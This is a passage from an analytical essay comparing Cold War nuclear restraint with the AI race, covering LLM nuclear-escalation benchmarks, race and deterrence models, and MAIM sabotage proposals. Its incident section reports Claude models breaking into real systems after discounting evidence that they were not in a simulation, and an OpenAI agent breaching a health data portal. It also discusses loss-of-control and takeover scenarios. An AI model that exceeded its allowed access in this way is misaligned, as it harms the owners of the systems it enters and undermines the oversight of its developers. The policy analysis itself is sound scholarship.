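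*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler design with far more data. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The country and wording varied, and each model answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 to 23 percent across models. Every model chose to use them less than 2 percent of the time.

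Small rates like these can still produce frequent nuclear use over a long crisis. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games that long would include it. The figure in Payne's games was 95 percent, so his rules and scenarios probably also pushed the models toward escalation.

Jensen and colleagues also found that a model often gave different answers when asked the same escalation question repeatedly. All five answers matched only 43 percent of the time, and in 24 percent of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This weakens Payne's comparison of the alliance games, because each pairing played that scenario only once. Some of the apparent difference in character between Claude and GPT-5.2 may be due to chance.

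Neither experiment shows how humans would behave. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their models answered single questions without facing an opponent. Payne cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Language models are also trained on the theories that researchers want to test with them. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* suggests that nuclear strategists should write with this in mind. A model whose reasoning resembles Schelling's may be repeating him, so the resemblance is poor evidence that leaders in a crisis would reason that way. The simulations do show that a rivalry modelled on 1962 need not end in compromise when the players and rules differ.

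### Whether one crisis can test a general claim

Preble and Ruiz object to using the missile crisis to test theories at all. They argue that the crisis happened under circumstances that will never recur, and that treating Kennedy's experience as one observation among others is a "categorical error". They think history can show how people might react under uncertainty but cannot supply laws that predict what the next leader will do. They therefore argue that scholars should reconstruct what the participants thought and feared.

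One crisis cannot show how often nuclear rivals compromise, but it can count against a general claim. If Kennedy and Khrushchev had deliberately gone to war while expecting it to destroy both countries, that would have been strong evidence against Jervis's thesis. They did not, which should count slightly in the thesis's favor. One crisis also contains many decisions, and the record of how people reached them can support or weaken a theory about their reasons.

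The objection applies just as much to explanations that stress individuals. Preble and Ruiz conclude that a different officer in Arkhipov's place would, in some cases, almost certainly have acted differently. That is also a claim about something that never happened, and it rests on a general idea of how naval officers behave. Anyone who says Kennedy's character saved the peace makes a similar claim about other presidents.

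Comparison with other crises can help answer this question, though it cannot establish a general law. Preble and Ruiz describe how Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao Island in March 1969 and killed 31 of them. Fighting spread along the border over the next few months. The Soviet Union broadcast threats into China in Mandarin, and a KGB officer in Washington asked what the United States would do if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear installations. The two countries opened talks in October. Mao Zedong and Leonid Brezhnev were very different leaders from Kennedy and Khrushchev, yet their crisis followed a similar course. Nuclear weapons did not prevent it from starting, but the two sides stopped before a major war.

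The resemblance gives some support to the structural explanation, but the support is limited because China's nuclear force was small and vulnerable, and Mao may have opened talks because he was weaker. No crisis between nuclear powers has ended in nuclear war, so scholars also cannot compare leaders who stopped short of it with leaders who did not.

### How much structure explains

The crisis of 1962 supports a narrower structural explanation than Waltz's. Any leaders who still had something to save, not just Kennedy and Khrushchev, would have had strong reasons to stop short of nuclear war. But those reasons did not keep Khrushchev from starting the crisis, and Kennedy could not tell from them which response was safest.

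Structure also produced much of the danger. Any two leaders with these forces would have had bombers on alert, submarines out of contact and warning systems that could fail. B-59 would still have carried a nuclear torpedo under a captain other than Savitsky. A structural explanation therefore gives grounds for confidence that fear will keep leaders from deliberate war, but also for alarm about accidental war.

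Even when structural restraint is strong, the outcome can depend on who holds office if several people could each start a war. As a hypothetical example, suppose that five people in different posts could each have started a war, and that 95 percent of the plausible holders of each post would have held back. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all five held back would be 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 percent. Structure would then explain most of what each person did, but the chance of war would still have been about 23 percent.

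| What needs explaining | What structure explains | What it leaves to people or chance | How much structure explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start of the crisis | Why the Soviet Union wanted more missiles within range of the United States | Khrushchev's decision to send them to Cuba in secret | A little |
| The blockade | Why Kennedy worried about where an attack would lead | Why he chose a blockade when capable advisers preferred an air strike | Some |
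| The settlement | Why both leaders wanted a way out and accepted political costs to get it | Its terms, its timing, and whether Kennedy would wait for an answer | Most |
| The near misses | Why forces on alert produced dangerous accidents and misunderstandings | Why none of them led to nuclear war | Most of the danger, little of the escape |

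## Whether AI rivals face a shared danger that restrains them

Governments and companies competing to build advanced AI may also face a shared danger. The leading developers are American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Chinese companies are trying to catch up. The most likely shared danger is loss of control, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. People who worry about this are mostly thinking of superintelligence, a system far better than humans at almost every intellectual task. Nobody has built one yet.

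Restraint in 1962 depended on five conditions. Competition over AI satisfies them only in part.

| Condition | October 1962 | Competition over AI |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster that would hit both sides | War would have ruined the Soviet Union and probably destroyed some American cities | An uncontrolled superintelligence could harm everyone, but nobody knows how likely that is |
| Leaders who believed in it | Kennedy and Khrushchev both did | Some developers do, while governments send mixed signals |
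| No escape by getting ahead | A lead of 12 to 1 did not convince Kennedy that he could avoid retaliation | Many people expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage |
| A recognizable point at which to stop | Bombing Soviet troops, invading Cuba or using a nuclear weapon | Systems improve gradually, and rivals have agreed on no line |
| People able to stop | Two leaders with imperfect control of their forces | Several companies and at least two governments |

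### A disaster that nobody has seen

In 1962 leaders did not know whether the crisis would lead to war, but they knew what a nuclear weapon would do to a city. With AI, even the result of finishing the project is uncertain, because a superintelligence might not stay under control. Waltz's point that large errors in estimating the danger do not matter therefore does not hold for AI. A leader who puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 faces a very different decision from one who puts it at 1 in 3.

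Expert estimates of the danger from AI vary widely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers. Between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster such as permanent loss of human control. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that a senior safety researcher at Anthropic gave a 10 percent chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. These are guesses by serious people, but no one can check them against past cases.

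AI developers also have a reason for optimism that Kennedy lacked, since he could not have made a nuclear war safe by fighting it carefully. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully people train and test their systems. He is probably right, but the same belief lets each developer regard its own project as safe and its rivals' as dangerous.

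### How much risk a racing state would accept

The critical-risk formula, (W − C)/(W − D), shows how much a competitor's beliefs matter. W is now the value of winning the race, C the value of losing it safely, and D the value of losing control of the system. All the numbers below are invented.

| Belief | W | C | D | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nuclear example, in which conceding is a modest setback | 1 | −1 | −100 | About 2% |
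| Winning is decisive, and losing is half as bad as disaster | 50 | −50 | −100 | About 67% |
| Winning is decisive, but losing is a modest setback | 50 | −1 | −100 | 34% |
| Neither winning nor losing changes very much | 5 | −5 | −100 | About 10% |
| Disaster means human extinction and counts for far more | 50 | −50 | −10,000 | About 1% |
| An enforceable agreement worth 40 replaces losing | 50 | 40 | −100 | About 7% |

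A state with the beliefs in the second row would keep racing even if it thought disaster slightly more likely than not. It fears disaster as much as the leader in the nuclear example does, but it expects far more from winning and fears losing far more than that leader does.

People dispute both of those expectations. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. Roussel and colleagues note that *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) challenges that assumption. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, accepts that a superintelligence might overwhelm every defence, but cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that countries took years or decades to absorb technologies such as electricity. If AI spreads in that way, a country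 that comes second can still catch up, and losing the race resembles the modest setback in the table.

How bad the disaster would be matters just as much. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites the physicist Arthur Compton, who discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere and thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Someone with his values would accept almost no risk of that kind, however much they feared their enemy. The United States carried out the test in 1945, after its physicists had concluded that ignition was extremely unlikely.

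There is a further difference from 1962 that the formula leaves out. When Khrushchev withdrew his missiles, the danger of war fell for both sides. A state that stops building AI while its rival continues may still suffer if the rival loses control. Let q be the chance of that. Stopping is then worth (1 − q)C + qD instead of C, and the highest risk at which a state will race becomes

[(W − C) + q(C − D)]/(W − D)

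If q is 10 percent, a state with the values in the nuclear example would accept a risk of about 12 percent, up from 2 percent, and its fear of disaster would become a reason not to stop alone.

Katzke and Futerman give a similar example. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that, if it holds back, China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. A government that thinks loss of control and Chinese domination are equally bad will go ahead. Both calculations assume that winning removes the danger from the rival's project. If the loser keeps building, the winner has added its own risk to the rival's.

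### What models of risky races add

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early model of teams that can win by neglecting safety. Each team has a randomly drawn level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is ability minus safety, builds the AI. The project succeeds with probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is the teams' enmity. Disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so when e is 1, losing is as bad as disaster.

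Enmity (e) in this model equals the critical risk. If winning is worth 1 and disaster 0, losing is worth (C − D)/(W − D), so e is (W − C)/(W − D). Enmity is therefore 0.02 in the nuclear example and 0.67 in the decisive race. If a team that abandons all safety can make up for the largest possible gap in ability, the model's formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Enmity | Two teams, abilities unknown | Two teams, abilities known to all | Five teams, abilities unknown | Five teams, abilities known to all |
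|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| 0.67 | 25% | 52% | 70% | 75% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% | 83% |

The danger rises with more teams, more enmity and, more surprisingly, more knowledge of the teams' abilities. When everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader takes only as many safety precautions as its lead allows, which is almost none when the lead is narrow. Waltz thought exact knowledge of the damage a war would do would prevent wars, but knowing that a rival is close behind has the opposite effect. There are exceptions. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, disaster is less likely when both teams know both abilities (42 percent) than when each knows only its own (56 percent).

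A lead does not guarantee safety either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that can deploy a technology at once or wait until they learn to reduce its risks. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, holds back unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile state that is slightly behind will gamble on a risky version, so the shared danger falls if that state draws level. An American lead over China could therefore be more dangerous than parity if China were close enough to have a chance of winning and feared losing enough to gamble. They also find that states may respond to a safer technology by deploying riskier versions of it, which offsets part of the benefit of safety research.

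Roussel and colleagues ask when a state would stop out of self-interest. In their model each of two states either races, with a 15 percent chance of disaster if it wins, or pauses. They measure the cost of disaster in units of what a safe victory is worth. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give three results:

- If the cost is below about 1.6, both race.
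- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so.
- Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

On this scale, the loss is 0.5 in the decisive race and about 50 in the nuclear example. The first pair of states would race, while both states in the second pair would stop without needing an agreement.

In the model, unequal states can behave differently. If one state would win 88 percent of the time when both race, and the cost is between about 1.4 and 3.6, that state pauses while the weaker one races. American opponents of a pause fear this outcome. But the model probably makes pausing look too attractive, because a state that pauses can still win, only more slowly and without danger, whereas a real moratorium would postpone the prize for everyone.

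### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence imply that countries should not race. These assumptions are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar objection to Aschenbrenner, who seemed to assume that the United States could build superintelligence without provoking a preventive war.

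The United States might avoid war by keeping the project secret, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that it could hide something so large. China might also hold back from attacking because it expected to win the race. In that case the race would be close, and the Americans would have no time to spare for safety.

Their second argument is that a system able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. They would have little time to learn how to control it, because the system would have to improve extremely fast to gain such an advantage before rivals could respond. The third argument is that the few people in charge of such a system could overthrow their own government, so winning the race might end the democracy a country had raced to protect.

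They conclude that the competitors face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. If racing alone were worth 9, that chance would have to be more than one in two. If racing alone were worth more than 10, each state would race whatever the other did, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

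The disagreement is about whether winning the race alone would leave a government worse off than joining an agreement. The argument that it would is strong against someone who expects superintelligence to be all-powerful. It is weaker against a government that expects a large but limited advantage, because that government has less to fear from a Chinese attack or a domestic coup. Such a government might never decide to race to superintelligence, and could just let its companies keep improving their products.

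### Where to stop, and who could do it

AI developers have no steps as easy to tell apart as stopping a ship and bombing a missile site were for Kennedy. According to the Modern War Institute, American and British aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, and some officials still refused to believe the result. No comparable method will detect a rival's first superintelligence, and even its makers may take a while to agree on what they have built.

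The most popular proposed line is recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance. But companies already use models in their research, and human guidance is a matter of degree.

An agreement would also be difficult to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement can show that an AI system is safe. Inspectors could more easily check whether anyone was training a very large system, because data centres are big and use a lot of electricity. Katzke and Futerman rely on this, and add that a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI. Such a difference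 is doubtful while the companies closest to superintelligence make their money by selling their models to the public.

No single company can end the AI race the way Kennedy and Khrushchev could together end the confrontation in 1962. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so if one stopped, others would soon pass it. The US government could in principle stop all of them, but it would still have to consider China.

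### What developers and governments have done

Anthropic is a useful test because Amodei worked on the dangers of AI for years before he helped found it. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. We would expect this from the arithmetic above, since a developer that stops alone gives up the prize without removing the danger. It is also evidence for a structural explanation, though a discouraging one, because even people who were unusually afraid of losing control of AI behaved much like other competitors once they were in the race.

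On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

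Fear has had some effect, however. In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that safety work needed time to keep up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was slowing his company's development too.

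Two months later, Amodei gave details. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). The company also promised to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to improve later ones.

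Critics thought this was far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens the new offer to slowing to 85. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he wants a pause followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

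A six-week delay is a real sacrifice when competitors are only months apart, and Anthropic says it would extend the delay if necessary. The delay resembles Kennedy's handling of the blockade, which reduced the danger of an accident without ending the contest. But Kennedy also sought a settlement with the Soviet Union, and a company cannot negotiate one with China.

The US and China have begun to talk about AI. Worry about catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's September 2026 meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). In Washington, Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control", but Trump, who had said earlier that month that "whoever wins with AI wins", resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The two sides agreed to set up a channel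 for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

This shows that both governments take the danger seriously enough to discuss it, but it does not show restraint, because neither promised to build anything more slowly. The channel is closer to the direct line that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, which made crises easier to manage but did not limit anyone's weapons. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it hard for them to act together.

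### Whether incidents could create a shared fear

Some AI systems have already done things their developers did not intend. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

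Amodei published his first call for slower progress three days after the last of these disclosures, so the incidents may have influenced him. But he has said no security incident prompted the six-week delay, and no public evidence clearly connects any developer's slowdown to a break-in. Governments may also learn of incidents too late to react. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health data portal in June, and the government learned of it only in September.

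There is still a good case that visible incidents could change the leaders' behavior. Kennedy and Khrushchev became more cautious when the danger felt close, and Hiroshima had shown everyone what the weapons could do. A serious but limited AI accident might provide a similar demonstration. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is already rising, citing polls, open letters by scientists and the safety institutes governments set up after an international summit in 2023. If leaders came to see disaster as extinction rather than a severe loss, the critical risk in the table would fall from 67 percent to 1 percent, even if they still thought winning decisive and neither the technology nor the balance of power changed.

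But the evidence for this hope is thin. Polls and new institutes show that people are worried, but they don't show how much a government would give up. Leaders may also draw other lessons from an accident. If engineers trace the accident to a configuration error and fix it, people may conclude that the safeguards work, as some scholars have concluded about the near misses of 1962. A government might be more impressed by how easily an AI system broke into its target, and want such a system for itself.

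Timing is another problem. Fear helped in 1962 because both leaders felt it while they could still stop. An AI disaster large enough to convince every sceptic might leave nobody able to stop it. The hope that fear will restrain AI rivals therefore depends on an accident frightening enough to change minds in both capitals but small enough to recover from, which could happen but which nobody can plan on.

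### How AI could weaken nuclear restraint

AI could also weaken existing nuclear restraint. Second-strike capability now depends largely on submarines and mobile missiles that an enemy cannot find. The Modern War Institute describes how advanced AI might find them by combining data from many sensors, including ones that detect tiny changes in water temperature or a submarine's wake. If a state could locate all of its rival's weapons at once, it might hope to escape retaliation, which would remove one of the conditions for restraint.

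An attacker would need extraordinary success to rely on AI for a disarming first strike. Suppose a state has eight missile submarines at sea, and AI gives its enemy a 90 percent chance of finding and sinking each one. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one submarine survives is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 percent. If the enemy's chance against each submarine rises to 99 percent, that probability is still about 8 percent, well above the risk that a leader in the nuclear example would accept. A single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of targets. The chances might not be independent, however, because one breakthrough in tracking could expose every submarine, or a flaw in it could let them all escape.

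AI can also help the side that is hiding. The Modern War Institute expects it to produce better decoys, such as underwater drones that imitate a submarine, and false images that confuse an enemy's satellites. The institute predicts a faster version of the old contest between hiding and finding, in which neither side keeps a decisive lead for long or can be sure that it has one. That uncertainty could make states build more weapons and spy more aggressively. It could also discourage a first strike, because an attacker could not be sure where the targets were.

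Even if the tracking never worked, a government that believed its submarines had become visible might prepare its missiles to fire sooner or hand more of the decision to machines. Washington and Beijing have both committed to human control over nuclear decisions. But Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system for passing on the authority to retaliate if an attack cuts off the leadership, and North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system. More states might adopt such arrangements if they doubted that their weapons would survive, and officers would then have less time during a false alarm like the one at Moorestown to wait and see whether anything exploded.

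## Whether threats of sabotage could restrain an AI race

A state that fears losing control of AI gains little by stopping alone, because its rival may build the dangerous system anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) works this out in a formal model and compares the result with a nuclear standoff. Suppose that a nuclear first strike has a probability π of disarming the enemy and otherwise brings a disaster of size D. If acting costs I, the strike pays only when the prize is worth at least

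(I + (1 − π)D)/π

If I is 1 and D is 100, both invented values, the prize must be worth about 12 when the strike has a 90 percent chance of success and 910 when it has a 10 percent chance. A worse disaster raises both figures. In the paper's model of an AI race, D drops out because a state that waits does nothing to reduce the chance of disaster. That assumption is extreme, since the rival might fail or take more care, but it explains why a state might want some way to stop its rival's project.

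Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is the most developed proposal for restraining an AI race through threats of sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced it in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, a state that makes an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If the threat worked on both sides, each could hold back without fearing that the other would go ahead.

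### The argument for MAIM

The argument starts from states' interest in survival. If a rival builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, the rival might dominate everyone else, as the conquistadors did the Aztecs. If the rival loses control of it, the system might harm every country. Either possibility gives a state that is behind a reason to stop the project. This is an advantage over most arguments for restraint in AI, because leaders do not have to agree on how likely a loss of control is, and a government that dismisses that danger can still fear domination.

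A lead in AI is less certain to let one state dominate the others. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), pointing out that China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal American models. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that recursive self-improvement, which they call an intelligence recursion, could suddenly turn a short lead into a large one.

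The political scientist James Fearon thinks even a large lead in AI would not let a state disarm a nuclear rival. He explains why in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. An attacker could not rehearse such a complicated strike in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or find other ways to deliver them. If Fearon is right, a nuclear state that lost the race could still deter an invasion, so it would have less reason to risk war over a data centre. But Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, warns in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent might attack anyway.

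The threatened responses escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on the project and might then secretly corrupt the training of a model. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks, bomb data centres or, at the extreme, attack targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder measures gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough.

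Hendrycks and his co-authors claim that MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers. They were more cautious in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they wrote that they expected it to "become the default regime". The physical conditions for MAIM largely exist. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the most advanced projects need data centres that are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. It is harder to find evidence that leaders expect sabotage and plan around it.

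The paper also recommends ways to make this arrangement more stable. Rivals would tell each other which projects they would sabotage and how they would escalate. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and leave them unfortified. Inspections would help each side tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. But a company that left its systems open to Chinese saboteurs would probably make them easier for criminals to enter too.

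### Punishing a society or stopping a project

A state can deter an enemy in two main ways. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm so severe that the enemy would regret acting even if it got what it wanted, while deterrence by denial persuades the enemy that it won't get what it wants. Nuclear retaliation is punishment, because it comes after an attack and destroys the attacker's society without saving the defender's. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is mostly denial, because sabotage destroys a rival's AI project before it succeeds.

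Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable trigger, a known attacker and a retaliatory force that would survive. They find that most of these are missing or doubtful in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two arrangements differ and call the comparison a teaching aid. They write that MAIM is closer to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. MAIM does not depend on a surviving force or on knowing who carried out an attack, because sabotage can ruin a project even if the attacker is never identified.

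They are right about that, but denial has a weakness of its own, which the critical-risk formula shows. The formula, (W − C)/(W − D), gives the highest chance of failure at which trying to win the race is still worthwhile. W is the value of winning, C is the value of holding back and losing, and D is the value of trying and failing because of sabotage. The values below are invented.

| Situation | W | C | D | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
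|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing is slightly worse than losing the race | 50 | −50 | −60 | 91% |
| The same, but the race matters much less | 5 | −5 | −15 | 50% |
| The saboteur also damages the rest of the economy | 50 | −50 | −150 | 50% |
| Failing brings nuclear war | 50 | −50 | −5,000 | 2% |
| Each side can stop the other, so holding back keeps things as they are | 50 | 0 | −10 | 83% |
| An agreement worth 40 replaces losing | 50 | 40 | −60 | 9% |

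In the first row, a state with a 90 percent chance of failure can expect 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × (−60), or −49, from trying. Holding back is worth −50, so it tries. The high chance of failure doesn't deter it because failing, at −60, is only a little worse than holding back.

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr made this objection in a RAND essay, "Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage". Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that a state that halts its own programme bears "essentially the same costs" as one that is attacked. If the costs were exactly the same, C would equal D, the fraction would equal 1, and nothing short of certain failure would deter anybody.

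Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that is not deterred. Such a state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, might choose less alarming methods, and would reveal its intentions if it pressed on. The first row partly supports them, since a state that tries there still fails nine times out of ten. But this is obstruction, which would work even on a leader who felt no caution. It also wouldn't end the contest, because a state that made ten separate attempts, each with a 10 percent chance of success, would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

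The fifth row represents MAIM working as intended. Holding back is now safe because neither side can win, but the prize is so large that a state would still take a gamble with an 83 percent chance of failure. An acceptable agreement reduces the temptation far more. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push rivals toward such an agreement. A threat did help to produce the settlement of 1962, but Kennedy also offered Khrushchev something in return.

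### Whether rivals could see what they were attacking

A state has to recognize a rival's bid for dominance before it can sabotage it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this would be very difficult. Governments can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, R1, that had needed much less computing than comparable American models, and American officials said it had surprised them. Progress might also come too fast for spies to report in time, or be spread across a dozen companies with many sites. Spying can also provoke a rival, especially since the secrets that reveal its progress could help the spying country catch up.

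Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose 1 large AI project in 100 is a real bid, and spies recognize 90 percent of the real bids but mistake 5 percent of the harmless projects for bids. Among 1,000 projects, they would raise 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so roughly 85 percent of the alarms would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their inspection proposals would improve visibility. The first point is only partly convincing. A government with bad intelligence would be frightened in any case, but it is more likely to attack on the basis of a wrong estimate if it already has a policy of sabotage and the means to carry it out.

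In her paper in the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period in which neither side knows how far the other has got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Sabotage that delayed both sides without stopping them would make this period longer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, disagrees in the same collection because he thinks speed makes developers neglect safety. If he is right, a delay could be worth some extra uncertainty.

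### Whether anyone could draw a line

In April 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, published another critique. *Refining MAIM*, which gives its author's own opinions, argues that a deterrent needs a red line that the rival must cross to get what it wants, that the other side can monitor, and that both understand. Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. The essay objects that this is very late, because such a system is only a short step from ordinary automated programming. Developers could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. They might cross it without trying, since a model that becomes better at programming in general also becomes better at AI research.

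Hendrycks and Khoja say that most forecasters expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. Courts enforce laws that require people to be "reasonable", and American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The generals didn't specify how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

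This last example may hurt their case. If a vague American threat has protected the power grid from Chinese hackers, it may also protect American data centres, and China could not carry out the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

The crisis of 1962 suggests that the timing of a warning matters more than its precision. Kennedy's September warning was fairly clear but came months too late. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most of the leading AI companies are already planning for an intelligence recursion. A government that objects only when one is near may find, as Kennedy did, that its rival has already committed itself.

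The plan is also somewhat circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but MIRI's essay points out that a state cannot credibly threaten to enforce a line if it needs inspections to see whether a rival has crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with ordinary spying and a vague line, then make the line clearer through talks. That is possible while security at AI companies is weak. The essay instead proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. These are easier to watch, but banning them would also delay many of the benefits of AI.

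### Whether sabotage would work without starting a war

Past sabotage gives limited grounds for confidence that such threats could restrain an AI race. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. MIRI's essay estimates that it affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Engineers who found that someone had tampered with an AI model could restore an earlier version, and operators could switch off their machines before a worm had spread through all of them. According to the essay, the American and Chinese players in strategy games based on an AI race have often sabotaged each other in secret. Both projects slowed down, but neither stopped. These games are too few to prove much.

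Bombing would do more damage, but Mazarr doubts that the United States or China could do enough of it. He writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also repeats the earlier RAND essay's point that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack, so the threat could fail in the case it was designed for. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that advanced AI still depends on a limited number of enormous sites, and that protecting them would take years and put a developer behind its competitors. How long that remains true depends on whether companies learn to train models across many smaller sites.

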